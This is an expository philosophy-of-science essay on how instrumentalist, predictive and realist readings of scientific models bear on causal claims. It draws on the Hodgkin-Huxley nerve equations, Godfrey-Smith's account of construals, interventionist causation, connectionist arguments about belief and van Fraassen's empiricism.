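# Instrumentalist, predictive and realist attitudes toward scientific models, and what each allows one to conclude about causal structure

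## Models, target systems and causal structure

Instrumentalists value a scientific model for its predictions, while realists take its success as evidence about hidden things, such as particles, forces and mechanisms. People have mostly argued about these attitudes as views of science in general, but the same disagreement can arise over a single model, where it affects which experiments seem worth running.

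In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse, based on experiments on the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre thick enough to take an electrode inside. They held the voltage across its membrane at a series of chosen values and recorded the sodium and potassium currents. From these records they derived equations for how readily each ion crosses the membrane. The equations then reproduced the shape, speed and threshold of the impulse, which Hodgkin and Huxley had not used to fit them. In the equations, the membrane's potassium conductance is proportional to n⁴, where n is a number between 0 and 1 that changes with voltage and time.

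Someone who uses these equations only to compute when a nerve will fire can treat the 4 as the exponent that makes the curve fit. Another user might take it as a count of charged particles in the membrane. On that reading, n is the probability that one such particle has moved into a certain position, and potassium gets through only where four have moved. Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini (2025), in *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, describe how Hodgkin and Huxley themselves postulated four such particles for potassium, three for sodium, and one more that blocks the sodium path afterwards. But Hodgkin and Huxley also warned that the success of the equations was no evidence for the mechanism they had in mind, since equations of a very different form would probably have done as well.

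Someone who takes the charged particles in Hodgkin and Huxley's model to be real has a reason to look for the small electric current they would produce as they move across the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley tried to record this current, failed, and concluded that it could hardly exceed a few percent of the ionic currents. Experimenters first recorded this "gating current" in 1973, according to *Fifty years of gating currents and channel gating* (2023), and it was about 2% of the peak sodium current. In the 1980s biologists cloned several of the proteins through which the ions pass. Each has four similar parts, and each part contains a segment with four to seven positive charges. Catacuzzeno and Franciolini (2022), in *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels*, identify this segment as the molecular counterpart of the postulated particle. The model's equations stayed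 the same throughout, so someone who wanted only to predict firing times had no reason to look for gating currents.

### Description, model and target

A model, here, is a structure that someone studies to learn about a target system, which is a part or aspect of the real world. Some models are physical objects. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, US Army engineers built a 1:50 scale replica of some of the New Orleans canals and used it to study the effects of waves and high water. Other models are computer simulations, purely mathematical structures, or imaginary arrangements known not to exist, such as a frictionless plane or an infinitely large population of animals.

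Much recent philosophy of models starts from a picture that Ronald Giere proposed in 1988. In the version in Godfrey-Smith's *Models and Fictions in Science* (2009), a scientist specifies a model using words, mathematics or some other medium, works out how it behaves, and then looks for similarities between it and a target. The model is distinct from its description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates this with Newton's model of the solar system, which consists of orbiting spheres, while a description of it might consist of 517 English words. A physicist who rewrites the equations in new coordinates has a new description of the same model. In the squid case, the equations on the page are the description, the membrane that behaves exactly as they specify is the model, and the animal's axon is the target.

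Giere (2004), in *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, gives a simpler example. The equation F = −kx specifies a system in which a force pulls an object back toward its resting point in proportion to its displacement x. A physicist could apply this to a pendulum with a small swing, a weight on a spring, the end of a beam or a molecule of two atoms. If the physicist adds that x is the displacement of a weight on a spring, the equation gives a model of a weight on a spring but still makes no claim about the world. The physicist makes a claim by proposing that the motion of a particular spring agrees with the model's. The model's period of oscillation is 2π√(m/k), where m is the mass, so one can test the claim by measuring m and k, timing the real bounces and comparing the measured period with the calculated one.

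Similarity alone does not make one thing a model of another, since any two things are similar in countless respects. Giere therefore includes the user in his definition, in which a scientist uses a model to represent some aspect of the world for some purpose. When James Watson used a tin and cardboard model to represent DNA, his claim concerned only the arrangement of the parts. Scientists may also model the same thing differently for different purposes. Physicists model water as a collection of molecules when they study the jitter of suspended particles, and as a continuous fluid when they study flow through pipes.

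Critics of Giere's picture, drawing on Nelson Goodman, have objected that similarity is too easy to find to play this role. Godfrey-Smith replies that readers of Orwell's *Animal Farm* saw its special relation to Russia at once, even though everything is in some sense similar to everything else and farm animals did not rule Russia. His point is that people can pick out the relevant similarities without a general theory of similarity. This seems right, but comparing a model with its target can still take work. Engineers who tow a 1:100 model of a ship through water cannot multiply the resistance they measure by a hundred to get the full-size ship's resistance, because the relation between the two is complicated and nonlinear.

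Another objection comes from Arnon Levy and Adam Toon, who argue that there is no separate model between the description and the target. On their view, modelling means imagining the real target to be other than it is. This dispute is about what models are, and on either view what a scientist imagines differs from what the scientist believes about the target.

A model does not have to be accurate to count as a model. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom misrepresents atoms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) holds that any acceptable account of representation must allow for misrepresentation. The same article discusses a diner who declares that a salt shaker stands for Madagascar. The declaration gives the shaker a target, but nobody can learn anything about Madagascar from the shaker until someone specifies which of its features correspond to which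 features of the island.

Models also differ from theories in this respect. Philosophers usually take a theory to be a set of claims about how things are, often generalisations, that are true or false. Godfrey-Smith (2005) argues in *Folk Psychology as a Model* that a model contains no such claims. Scientists make claims with it through a separate commentary. Two scientists can therefore share a model and a target and still disagree because they have different construals, Godfrey-Smith's term for how a scientist takes the model to represent the target. Godfrey-Smith applies this account to only one of several styles of science, and does not count Darwin's *Origin of Species* as an example, whereas Giere meant the picture to cover theoretical science generally. In the 2004 paper, Giere declines to give "theory" a technical meaning because scientists use the word both for abstract principles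 and for the successful application of models built on them.

### Interventions and causal structure

Many of the claims scientists make with models are about causes. Later sections rely on an account of causation that comes mainly from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward. It starts from the everyday idea that if X causes Y, then changing X in the right way would change Y. The causal structure of a system is the set of facts about which of its variables would change if someone intervened on particular others.

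The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill to show how one writes such facts down. Some variables take the value 0 or 1 (whether the gas is connected, whether someone presses the igniter, whether the meat is on). The others run from 0 to 3: off, low, medium and high for the knob, the gas and the flame, and raw, rare, medium and well done for the meat. Three equations connect them:

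- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

This is a structural causal model. Each equation has an effect on the left and its direct causes on the right. A diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect shows which variables depend on which, but doesn't show the form of the dependence, here multiplication. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the equations give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat. Causes the model omits, such as oxygen, stay fixed at values that make the equations hold.

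An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the rest of the system to respond. In the model, this means replacing the equation for that variable with one that sets it to a constant. Suppose somebody uses kerosene and a match to make a low flame, regardless of the gas level. The second equation becomes Flame = 1. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because changes travel along the arrows only from cause to effect. Interventions give the arrows their meaning. There is an arrow from X to Y if intervening on X would change Y when all the other variables are held at some suitable combination of values.

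Someone who finds the flame of an undisturbed grill at 1 can infer that the knob is at 1, but someone who has set the flame to 1 without using the knob can infer nothing about the knob. A barometer is the standard example of this difference between observing a value and setting it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* also uses it. Falling air pressure lowers the reading and also brings on storms, so a storm is more probable when the reading is low, but pushing the needle down by hand does nothing to the weather. In Pearl's notation, where "do" marks a value that someone has set, P(storm | reading = low) is higher than P(storm), while P(storm | do(reading = low)) equals P(storm).

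Pearl and Woodward define interventions somewhat differently. For Pearl, an intervention on X replaces the mechanism that normally fixes X and leaves every other mechanism in the system intact. Those other mechanisms include whatever connects X to Y, which looks circular if the aim is to explain what it is for X to cause Y. Woodward's definition avoids mentioning that connection. It requires four things of an intervention on X with respect to Y:

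- It alone fixes the value of X.
- It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. A doctor who gives patients a useless pill breaks this condition if their expectations alone speed recovery.
- Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X is a cause of the intervention. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before deciding where to set the needle breaks this one.
- It leaves unchanged the other causes of Y, apart from those on the path through X.

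Both definitions use causal words, so neither reduces causation to something more basic. This is a problem for a philosopher who wants a reduction, but an experimenter can still use what is already known about some causal relations to find out about another.

The squid experiments show why laboratories intervene in a system instead of only recording it. In a nerve that fires normally, the voltage changes the membrane's conductance and the conductance changes the voltage, so a record of the two rising together does not establish which is driving the other. Hodgkin and Huxley used an apparatus to hold the voltage fixed, so that changes in conductance could no longer alter it. They also replaced the sodium outside the axon with choline, which cannot cross the membrane, and the inward current disappeared.

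A structural causal model, like any other model, has a description, a target and a user. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, quotes a remark by Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer that one may ask of any representation whether it is faithful. Even a simple regression line, Y = aX + U, where U stands for everything left out, can be used either to summarise how X and Y vary together in the records or to claim that an intervention raising X by one unit would raise Y by a. The records may fit both uses equally well. They may also fit rival sets of equations that differ only in what they imply about interventions, which is called observational equivalence.

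### Instrumentalism and realism

Instrumentalism is a family of views on which models and theories are tools for prediction, and their success gives no reason to believe in the unobservable things they refer to. Some instrumentalists have held that sentences about such things are neither true nor false and serve only as steps in a calculation. Bas van Fraassen's empiricism, which is instrumentalist in the broad sense, is more moderate: the sentences are true or false, but one need only believe what a successful theory implies about observable things. On any of these views, one can use n⁴ with complete confidence without having any opinion about charged particles.

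Realism is the view that successful science gives us reason to believe that its claims about hidden things are at least approximately true. Godfrey-Smith writes that by theorising we learn about the world, "and not only about its observable structure". Giere's example is the double helix. In 1953 nobody could observe the arrangement of the parts of DNA. The evidence was chemical proportions and Rosalind Franklin's X-ray photographs, and Giere does not see how an adequate account of science could call the conclusion that DNA is a double helix illegitimate. Watson's model was only approximately right, because its angles were not exactly those that later experiments found.

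Realism and instrumentalism both began as views about science as a whole, but a person can be a realist about one model and not about another. Giere is a realist about the double helix but sees no scientific question in whether gravity "really" consists of forces acting at a distance or of fields, because the two sets of principles generate exactly the same models. It is therefore more useful to ask what someone using a given model is entitled to believe on the available evidence than to ask Giere to choose one attitude for all models.

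### Neural networks and two kinds of modelling

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. A typical unit in a layer multiplies each number it takes from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, which gives the unit's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations are computed anew for each input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, some layers also contain attention heads. For each position in a text, a head computes how much to draw on other positions, usually earlier ones, and brings in a mixture of their information. The weights are learned in training, which starts from random weights, runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction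 that reduces the error, repeating this many times. For a language model, the examples are passages of text and the desired output is the next word or piece of a word.

A neural network is in one respect an ideal subject for causal study. Every activation has its own equation, so the whole network is a structural causal model with very many variables. A researcher can overwrite any activation and let the computation continue, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense and a far cleaner one than a physiologist can manage. The researcher usually lacks a shorter account, with a few variables that people can interpret.

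Engineers call a trained network "the model", which makes it easy to confuse two relations. If they train a network on years of barometer readings and storm reports until it forecasts storms well, they can treat it as a model of those data or of the weather that produced them. (Philosophers of science also use "model of data" in a different sense, for a cleaned-up version of raw measurements.) In either case the target is outside the network, and one can ask whether anything inside the network corresponds to air pressure itself, since the records contain only barometer readings and storm reports.

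Suppose a researcher examines the same network and proposes that it calculates how far the reading has dropped in six hours and forecasts a storm when the drop passes a threshold. This proposal is also a model, and its target is the network. It could be right or wrong whether or not anything in the network corresponds to air pressure. The choice between instrumentalist and realist attitudes arises separately for the network as a model of the weather and for the proposal as a model of the network. A forecaster may care only about the network's outputs and still want a true account of its inner workings, to know when the forecasts will fail. Researchers test such an account by making matching interventions on it and on the network, then checking whether the results also match. This correspondence is called causal abstraction.

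## Godfrey-Smith's account: one model, several readings

In *Folk Psychology as a Model*, Godfrey-Smith imagines two scientists who construe the same model very differently. One treats it as an input-output device, the other as a faithful map of the target's inner workings. Both hope that the model resembles the target, but in different respects. A third scientist might expect it to match the target's basic architecture but not the details. Godfrey-Smith places such construals on a scale from more instrumentalist to more realist.

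We can name three parts of this scale. On a predictive reading, the user expects only the model's outputs, for given inputs, to match the target. On a map reading, the user also expects the model's parts and connections to match the target's parts and causal connections. On a partial-map reading, the user expects only some of this structure to match.

The map reading is a claim about causes. In *Reduction in Real Life*, Godfrey-Smith says that a model read this way represents "a hidden dependency structure inside the target system". Someone who reads Hodgkin and Huxley's equations as a map expects that if an experimenter could hold n fixed from outside, the potassium conductance would stay fixed too, even if the voltage changed. Someone who reads them only predictively has no such expectation, because for prediction n need not correspond to anything in the axon.

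The same paper has a simpler example, a machine that takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins and sells a Coke for 15 cents. This table predicts everything it does:

| Current state | After a 5-cent coin | After a 10-cent coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to state 2 | go to state 3 |
| 2 | go to state 3 | release a Coke, go to state 1 |
| 3 | release a Coke, go to state 1 | release a Coke and 5 cents, go to state 1 |

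The machine can reach state 3 after one 10-cent coin or two 5-cent coins. Suppose an engineer opens it and finds that a 10-cent coin trips a lever while 5-cent coins turn a wheel, leaving the machinery in different conditions. The table still gives the right output for every sequence of coins, so on the predictive reading the discovery doesn't count against it. On the map reading, the table is mistaken because no single condition of the machine corresponds to state 3. Godfrey-Smith considers both readings coherent and reports that philosophers at a 2005 conference were divided between them.

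A defender of the map reading could answer the engineer by matching state 3 to "lever tripped or wheel turned two notches". This would rescue the table, but allowing such matches would remove most of the map reading's content. Godfrey-Smith draws here on an argument by David Chalmers about models whose overall state consists of several interacting components. If each component can be matched to any condition of the whole physical system, however scattered, then every system with the right inputs and outputs fits the model, provided it also keeps a record of its inputs and has a dial that can rest in various positions. The model's apparent claim about inner structure then adds almost nothing to its predictions. A map reading therefore needs some restriction on what counts as a match. Requiring each component to correspond to its own region of the system would prevent the problem, and Chalmers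 also considers weaker requirements that might be enough.

### Target, version and construal

Changing a model's construal differs from changing its target or version. A physiologist who applies Hodgkin and Huxley's equations to a frog's nerve has chosen a new target. Replacing n⁴ with n⁵ produces a new version, because it changes the model's internal structure. A physiologist who used to regard the 4 as a convenient exponent and now regards it as a count of particles has changed only the construal.

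A user can also do without a construal for a while. Modellers sometimes explore a structure for its own sake, or suggest that the target works "something like this" without specifying in which respects. Godfrey-Smith sees this flexibility as an advantage when a system is complex and nobody yet knows its parts. Scientists then describe possible mechanisms and hope for some similarity to the real one. As they learn more, the description of a model can turn into a direct description of the mechanism. Even in mature fields, though, scientists keep idealised models because they are simple and cover many cases.

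### Belief and desire as a model

Godfrey-Smith summarised this general view of modelling in *The Strategy of Model-Based Science* (2006), using Richard Levins's work in evolutionary ecology as a case study. In the 2005 paper he applied it to folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people's behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires, hopes and fears to them. Philosophers had mostly thought that people do this either by using a theory of how minds work or by a kind of simulation, in which they apply their own reasoning to someone else's situation.

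Godfrey-Smith proposes that people use something like a model to interpret one another. Its core includes sensory input, behavioural output, a distinction between beliefs and desires, and the dependence of action on perceptions, memories, goals and temptations. To interpret a particular person, they fill in a specific profile from these elements and work out what someone with that profile would do. Interpreters who don't know how certain beliefs and desires would interact can still find out by simulation, trying them out in their own reasoning.

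Different situations call for different construals of this model. A driver on the freeway who asks whether the man in the next car wants to turn left needs a prediction, and usually doesn't care exactly what is happening inside the man's head. A court that asks whether a defendant feared for his life when he fired the fatal shot is asking about an inner cause of his action, and an account that only predicted the shot would not answer the question.

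People can also move from one construal to another within a single conversation. Godfrey-Smith's example is a US marine who joined while war with Iraq was approaching, then applied for conscientious objector status a few months later, in April 2003, because he didn't want to kill people. Someone who asks what he was thinking when he joined can make progress without deciding how literally to take the answer. The conversation may later turn to a more realist question about what was actually going through his head.

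The model also has different versions. In the simplest, a person either believes something or does not. People use a version with degrees of belief when they ask "how sure was she?", and philosophers and psychologists have developed this into precise theories that assign numerical probabilities to beliefs. People also apply the model to different targets, such as a neighbour, the neighbour's dog or a political faction, and construe it somewhat differently in each case.

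Godfrey-Smith uses these distinctions to reinterpret a long debate about what folk psychology implies about the brain. Daniel Dennett argued in 1978 that it implies nothing about the causal processes inside people's heads. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit thought it makes fairly weak claims about them, Jerry Fodor stronger ones, and Stephen Stich stronger ones still. (Jackson later objected that his claims were strong in some respects but very safe, since behaviour provides so much evidence for them.) On Godfrey-Smith's view, folk psychology itself is committed to nothing. Each of these philosophers has described one possible construal and attributed it to the model, but all the construals are available and none is compulsory.

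Radu Bogdan also denies that commonsense psychology is committed to a definite architecture of the mind, but for a different reason. He considers it a social practice of coding, using and sharing information about other people, not an early attempt at a scientific theory.

### The argument from a small network

The strongest construal in this debate led to an argument that beliefs might not exist. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, there are no beliefs. They thought it was too early to tell whether human memory does work that way.

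Scientists can replace a theory and still accept that the things it refers to exist. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concluded that the planets did not exist. Chemists did conclude that phlogiston, the substance that burning objects supposedly gave off, did not exist. According to Ramsey and colleagues, the difference depends on whether the new theory contains anything one could identify with the old object, which they admit is a judgment call.

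They therefore had to establish what a thing must be like to count as a belief. Their answer, which they call propositional modularity, is that beliefs have meanings, cause other beliefs and actions, and are discrete, so that a person can gain or lose one at a time. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he infers that the butler is lying. People ordinarily assume there is a fact about whether he drew this inference from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

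Ramsey and colleagues then built a network for which such questions seemed to have no answer. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units (the units between input and output) and one output unit. Each of 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", had its own code across the input units. They trained the network with backpropagation, a standard method for calculating weight changes, until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It also responded correctly to two propositions outside its training set, classifying "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

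Network A stored its information about all 16 propositions in 73 numbers: 64 weights between the input and hidden units, four weights between the hidden units and the output, and a bias (a constant added to the unit's sum) for each of the five hidden and output units. Many of these numbers contributed to every response, and each number contributed to responses about many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it made no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular proposition had played a causal role in a given response.

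They contrasted this with an older kind of memory model, a diagram in which each proposition has its own node, linked to concepts such as "cat" and "paws". A researcher can delete one node without changing the rest. To see whether a network allowed anything similar, they trained Network B on the same 16 propositions plus one more. It differed from Network A in many places, and no identifiable part of it held the added proposition. Both networks stored the information that dogs have fur, as would countless others, but Ramsey and colleagues could find nothing in the units and weights that these networks had in common. Common sense, by contrast, treats the people who believe that dogs have fur as a genuine psychological group.

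Some critics doubted that a network of this sort could learn thousands of propositions. Ramsey and colleagues replied that their claim was conditional and would hold even if such networks failed. Language models have since removed the doubt about scale, but their success does not show that human memory works the same way.

A more serious worry is whether the networks really lack discrete states. The main evidence that they do is that information is spread across the weights and each weight serves several functions at once. But a pattern across all four hidden units might represent a proposition even if no single unit or weight does. Ramsey and colleagues discuss the objection that their networks code propositions discretely in a way that is not obvious. Settling this requires a rule for which patterns count as states of the network, much as the Coke machine required a rule for whether "lever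 tripped or wheel turned two notches" counts as one state.

Godfrey-Smith tries to dissolve the debate rather than answer it. He mentions Ramsey and colleagues only as defenders of a strong construal and does not discuss their network, but his account clearly applies to their argument, which requires folk psychology to be a theory committed to propositional modularity. If folk psychology is instead a model, modularity belongs to one demanding reading of it, which treats the model as a map. If human memory turned out to resemble Network A, that reading would be wrong, but the driver on the freeway could go on predicting left turns.

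Godfrey-Smith also expects cognitive scientists to keep only some parts of the folk model. In his work on the evolution of desire, for example, Kim Sterelny keeps little more than the contrast between states that register how things are and states that register what an animal wants. The new model partly resembles the old one, and Godfrey-Smith thinks it is a mistake to ask whether such work vindicates folk psychology or undermines it. Convenience will largely determine whether scientists keep using the word "desire".

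In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Frances Egan gives a reply that does not depend on treating folk psychology as a model. Even if networks like these do not support commonsense psychology, it does not follow that commonsense psychology is false. Quantum physics does not vindicate the ordinary view of middle-sized objects, but nobody infers from this that there are no tables or chairs.

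Godfrey-Smith's reply works well for the driver but less well for the lawcourt. A jury that wants to know whether a man fired out of fear or anger assumes, as Clouseau's admirers do, that there is a fact about which state caused him to fire. If the relevant parts of the brain work as Ramsey and colleagues thought Network A does, there may be no such fact, and calling folk psychology a model does not change that. Godfrey-Smith leaves room for this when he says that lawcourts use folk psychology to make deep causal claims "whether this activity is justified or not". His account prevents a single finding about memory from refuting every use of the model, but it also means that the model's success on the freeway does not support its use in court.

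### Standards for outputs and standards for structure

Michael Weisberg's *Simulation and Similarity* (2013) makes the idea of a construal more precise by dividing it into three parts: an assignment, a scope and a set of fidelity criteria. The assignment links parts of the model to parts of the target. In the squid case it links one variable to the voltage across the membrane, and it may or may not link n to the position of a charged particle. The scope covers the aspects of the target that the user wants the model to represent. For Hodgkin and Huxley these included the sodium and potassium currents, but not the chemistry by which the cell builds its membrane.

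Weisberg distinguishes two kinds of fidelity criteria, which are standards for how well a model must match its target. Dynamic criteria specify how close the model's output must come to what the target does, while representational criteria specify how well the model's internal structure must match the target's. For example, requiring Hodgkin and Huxley's equations to give the speed of the impulse to within 10% is a dynamic criterion, and requiring that something in the membrane correspond to n is a representational one.

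These standards can vary independently, which a single scale from instrumentalist to realist does not show. An engineer designing a nerve stimulator may require very accurate predictions and care nothing about structure. A biologist may accept a cell model that gets the firing rate wrong by half, as long as every channel in the model corresponds to a real kind of channel and the connections are right. The biologist is nearer the realist end of Godfrey-Smith's scale but tolerates much larger errors in the model's outputs. The biologist might respond to an error in the firing rate by only adjusting a parameter, when the same error would make the engineer abandon the model.

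### Whether a model comes with a key

Some philosophers think that a model comes with more of its interpretation than Godfrey-Smith allows. Working scientists usually encounter a model after somebody has labelled it and put it to use. In *Scientific Representation* (2022), James Nguyen and Roman Frigg argue that a model represents its target partly through a key. Like a map's legend, the key converts facts about the model, such as a model ship in a towing tank, into claims about the target. If the key is part of the model, then the model by itself does make a claim.

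This disagreement is partly about words, because Godfrey-Smith can count the key as part of the construal. The same wooden ship could also have different keys for different purposes. But once engineers use the model to learn about resistance, the physics of water determines which conversion gives the right answer. So when Godfrey-Smith says that no construal is mandatory, he means that the model's structure does not determine which one to use. Some construals are still better than others for a given target, and a user can choose one that is false.

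Published models usually come with part of their interpretation. Hodgkin and Huxley, for example, said which symbol stood for the membrane voltage. In Weisberg's terms, authors normally supply an assignment for the measurable quantities but often leave the standard of representational fidelity unstated. Two scientists can therefore share a model for years before they discover that they disagree about it.

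### Varied use and varied meaning

The philosopher Daniel Stoljar made a different objection to an early version of Godfrey-Smith's paper. People may use the same words strictly in one setting and loosely in another without a change in meaning. Someone who says "it's three o'clock" at two minutes to three has said something slightly false that is good enough for the purpose. Similarly, "he wants to turn left" might have one definite meaning everywhere, and drivers might need less evidence for it than juries.

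Godfrey-Smith accepts that this is possible and describes what its defenders would have to explain. If the real standards for having a belief are high, they have to explain why people so often attribute beliefs usefully, and without objection, when they have no evidence that those standards are met. If the real standards are low, they have to explain why much higher ones seem to apply in special contexts. He thinks either explanation can be given, and does not claim that his opponents carry the burden of proof.

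Godfrey-Smith supports his view with an incident at a conference for Pettit in Canberra in July 2003. The audience had been discussing the demanding standards of rationality that a creature might have to meet to have beliefs. Jackson then began a question by saying that he belonged to the faction that treats it as obvious that some animals have beliefs. Godfrey-Smith noticed what he calls an "uncertain shifting of gears" around the room. He thinks most people recognised that it is often reasonable to attribute beliefs to dogs and cats, and that they had been construing the same model in another way. He doesn't think they joined a faction or switched to a second dictionary sense of "belief".

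This anecdote fits his account but does not rule out Stoljar's, since people who had been speaking strictly and began to speak loosely would have hesitated in the same way. The objection is also stronger against folk psychology than against scientific models. "He wants to turn left" is already about a particular man and at least appears to be true or false, whereas an equation for an imaginary membrane is not about any squid until someone applies it to one. One could therefore accept Godfrey-Smith's view of scientific models while doubting that everyday talk of belief works the same way. His later *Models, Fictions, and Conditionals* (2019) connects models with conditional statements about what would happen if certain assumptions held.

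### Matching a structure and believing in it

Godfrey-Smith's scale has a predictive device at its instrumentalist end and a causal map at its realist end. This suggests that the more of a model's structure someone matches to the target, the more realist that person is. Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, argue that how much structure someone matches is a separate question from how realist they are. They discuss models of perception and reasoning that use Bayes' rule, a formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence.

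A simple model of this kind might describe how people judge the width of an object that they can both see and touch. It averages the estimates from sight and touch, weighting each in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of its error, so the more reliable estimate counts for more. Suppose the error is 1 mm for sight and 2 mm for touch. The weights are then in the ratio 1 to ¼, or 80% and 20%. If the object looks 50 mm wide and feels 55 mm wide, the model predicts a judgement of 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 55 = 51 mm.

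A researcher who takes a black-box approach uses such a model to describe how judgements depend on what people see and feel, without describing the processes in between. One who takes a mechanistic approach uses it to describe those processes, perhaps by proposing that something in the brain registers the two reliabilities. Williams and Drayson find that philosophers, including Mark Sprevak and Michael Rescorla, tend to equate the first approach with instrumentalism and the second with realism. In their view either approach can go with either attitude, which gives four combinations:

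| | The user believes in the match | The user only works with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs and outputs** | People's judgements really do depend on sight and touch in this way, including in cases nobody has tested. | The formula is a handy summary for designing a tool or an experiment. |
| **Inner structure as well** | The brain registers both reliabilities and weights the two estimates accordingly. | It is useful to reason as if the brain did this. |

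Philosophers tend to overlook the top left cell. Williams and Drayson defend it with the philosopher Stathis Psillos's criterion that something is real if it is indispensable to explaining well-established phenomena. The criterion does not require the explanation to describe a mechanism. For example, biologists explain that some cicadas have life cycles of a prime number of years because prime periods coincide less often with the cycles of other species. A realist can accept this explanation even though it leaves out the mechanism inside the insect that counts the years.

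Someone who leaves a mechanism out of a model need not doubt that the mechanism exists. David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system: the function it computes, the algorithm it uses and the hardware that carries out the algorithm. Many algorithms can compute the same function, so describing the function does not determine the algorithm or the hardware. As Williams and Drayson say, leaving these unspecified is different from doubting that the function has any physical implementation.

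Ned Block and others have objected that exact Bayesian calculations are often too demanding for any brain, so one can only be an instrumentalist about the models. Williams and Drayson reply that a realist needs only approximate truth, and that the brain may approximate the calculation by easier means. This seems fair, provided the realist says which features of the calculation the brain is supposed to preserve. Otherwise "approximately Bayesian" might mean only that the outputs are about right, which would move the claim from the bottom row of the table to the top.

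Their use of Psillos's criterion is more open to dispute, because empiricists such as van Fraassen deny that a thing's value in explanations is a reason to believe in it. But one can separate the rows of the table from the columns without the criterion. Suppose a formula describes how people's judgements depend on sight and touch. It implies that dimming the light, which makes sight less reliable, would shift their judgements toward touch. A researcher can believe this or merely find the formula convenient, and neither attitude involves a claim about the brain.

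Psillos (2022), in *Re-inflating Instrumentalism*, argues that using a theory as an instrument is consistent with realism, because a theory that correctly describes hidden things should also predict observable ones. To disagree with realists, instrumentalists must claim more than that theories are useful. Knowing that a scientist uses a model to make predictions therefore doesn't tell us which column he or she is in.

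In *Reduction in Real Life*, Godfrey-Smith speaks of "a spectrum or space of possible attitudes", which leaves room for this second dimension. The squid axon shows why it is needed. Hodgkin and Huxley proposed a match for n⁴ but did not treat the success of their equations as evidence for it, so they belong in the bottom row, nearer the right-hand column than the left. The discovery of the gating current gave physiologists a reason to move left, although the equations and the proposed match had not changed.

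## Using a model only to predict

Physiologists can use Hodgkin and Huxley's equations without believing in charged particles, and their reasons may differ. They may think that claims about such particles are neither true nor false, that nobody could have enough evidence to believe these claims, or that it would not matter if the claims were false. Or they may only need to know when a nerve will fire. People often call all four positions instrumentalism, but the arguments for and against each are different.

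An early defence of using a model without believing it appeared in 1543, in an unsigned preface to Copernicus's *On the Revolutions of the Heavenly Spheres*. Copernicus believed that the Earth moves around the Sun, but Andreas Osiander, the Lutheran theologian who oversaw the book's printing, wrote the preface without endorsing that belief. He argued that astronomers cannot discover the true causes of the heavenly motions, so their hypotheses need not be true or even probable, provided that the calculations agree with observation. He noted that two different arrangements of circles reproduced the Sun's apparent motion equally well, and that astronomers used the easier one. He added that astronomers kept using the standard arrangement for Venus even though it implied that the planet should look more than four times as wide at its nearest as at its farthest, which nobody had ever seen.

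Many astronomers, especially at Wittenberg, followed Osiander's advice. They computed planetary positions by Copernicus's methods while holding that the Earth stands still. Osiander had treated the model's implication that Venus changes in apparent width as false but harmless. Telescopes later showed that its width does change, by a factor of about six. The naked eye sees only a point of light, and Venus shows us a thin crescent when it is closest, so its brightness changes much less than its size.

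### Four positions

Unlike Osiander, the strictest instrumentalists deny that sentences about hidden things are true or false. *Models and Theories* (Frigg 2022) begins the modern history of the subject with the logical empiricists, who became prominent in the 1920s. Some of them tied the meaning of a sentence to the observations that would verify it. The sentence "the membrane contains charged particles" yields predictions only in combination with many others, so observation cannot verify it in isolation. A strict instrumentalist concludes that it works like a rule for inferring one set of instrument readings from another, which can be useful or useless but not true or false.

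The usual reply is that scientists use these sentences as premises. They predicted the gating current, for example, by combining the hypothesis of charged particles with the principle that moving charge is a current. An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are, so it is hard to say what made this one valid if one of its premises was not the kind of sentence that can be true. The strict instrumentalist can call the inference one more calculation, but then has to explain why two rules devised for different purposes should give a correct prediction when combined. Few philosophers now defend strict instrumentalism.

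Van Fraassen avoids this difficulty by accepting that the sentences are true or false. In *The Scientific Image* (1980) he calls a theory empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true, including those nobody ever observes. More exactly, he treats a theory as a family of models and requires at least one of them to have a part that matches all the observable phenomena. To accept a theory, on his account, is to believe that it is empirically adequate and to commit to working with it. Any true theory is also empirically adequate, so a theory can never be more likely to be true than to be empirically adequate. Someone who also believes in the unobservable parts takes an extra risk, and no possible observation could refute that extra belief without also refuting the more cautious one. He argues that the success of science is unsurprising, because scientists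 discard theories that fail, and so gives no reason for the extra belief.

Critics reply that the line between observable and unobservable things depends on human eyesight and has no special importance for weighing evidence. Van Fraassen allows conclusions about things nobody has seen, such as living dinosaurs, because someone present could have seen them. Paul Churchland and others have asked why the same kind of reasoning should not extend to molecules. Van Fraassen can answer that people may believe in molecules but science never requires them to. This is consistent, but it leaves the critics' question about evidence mostly unanswered.

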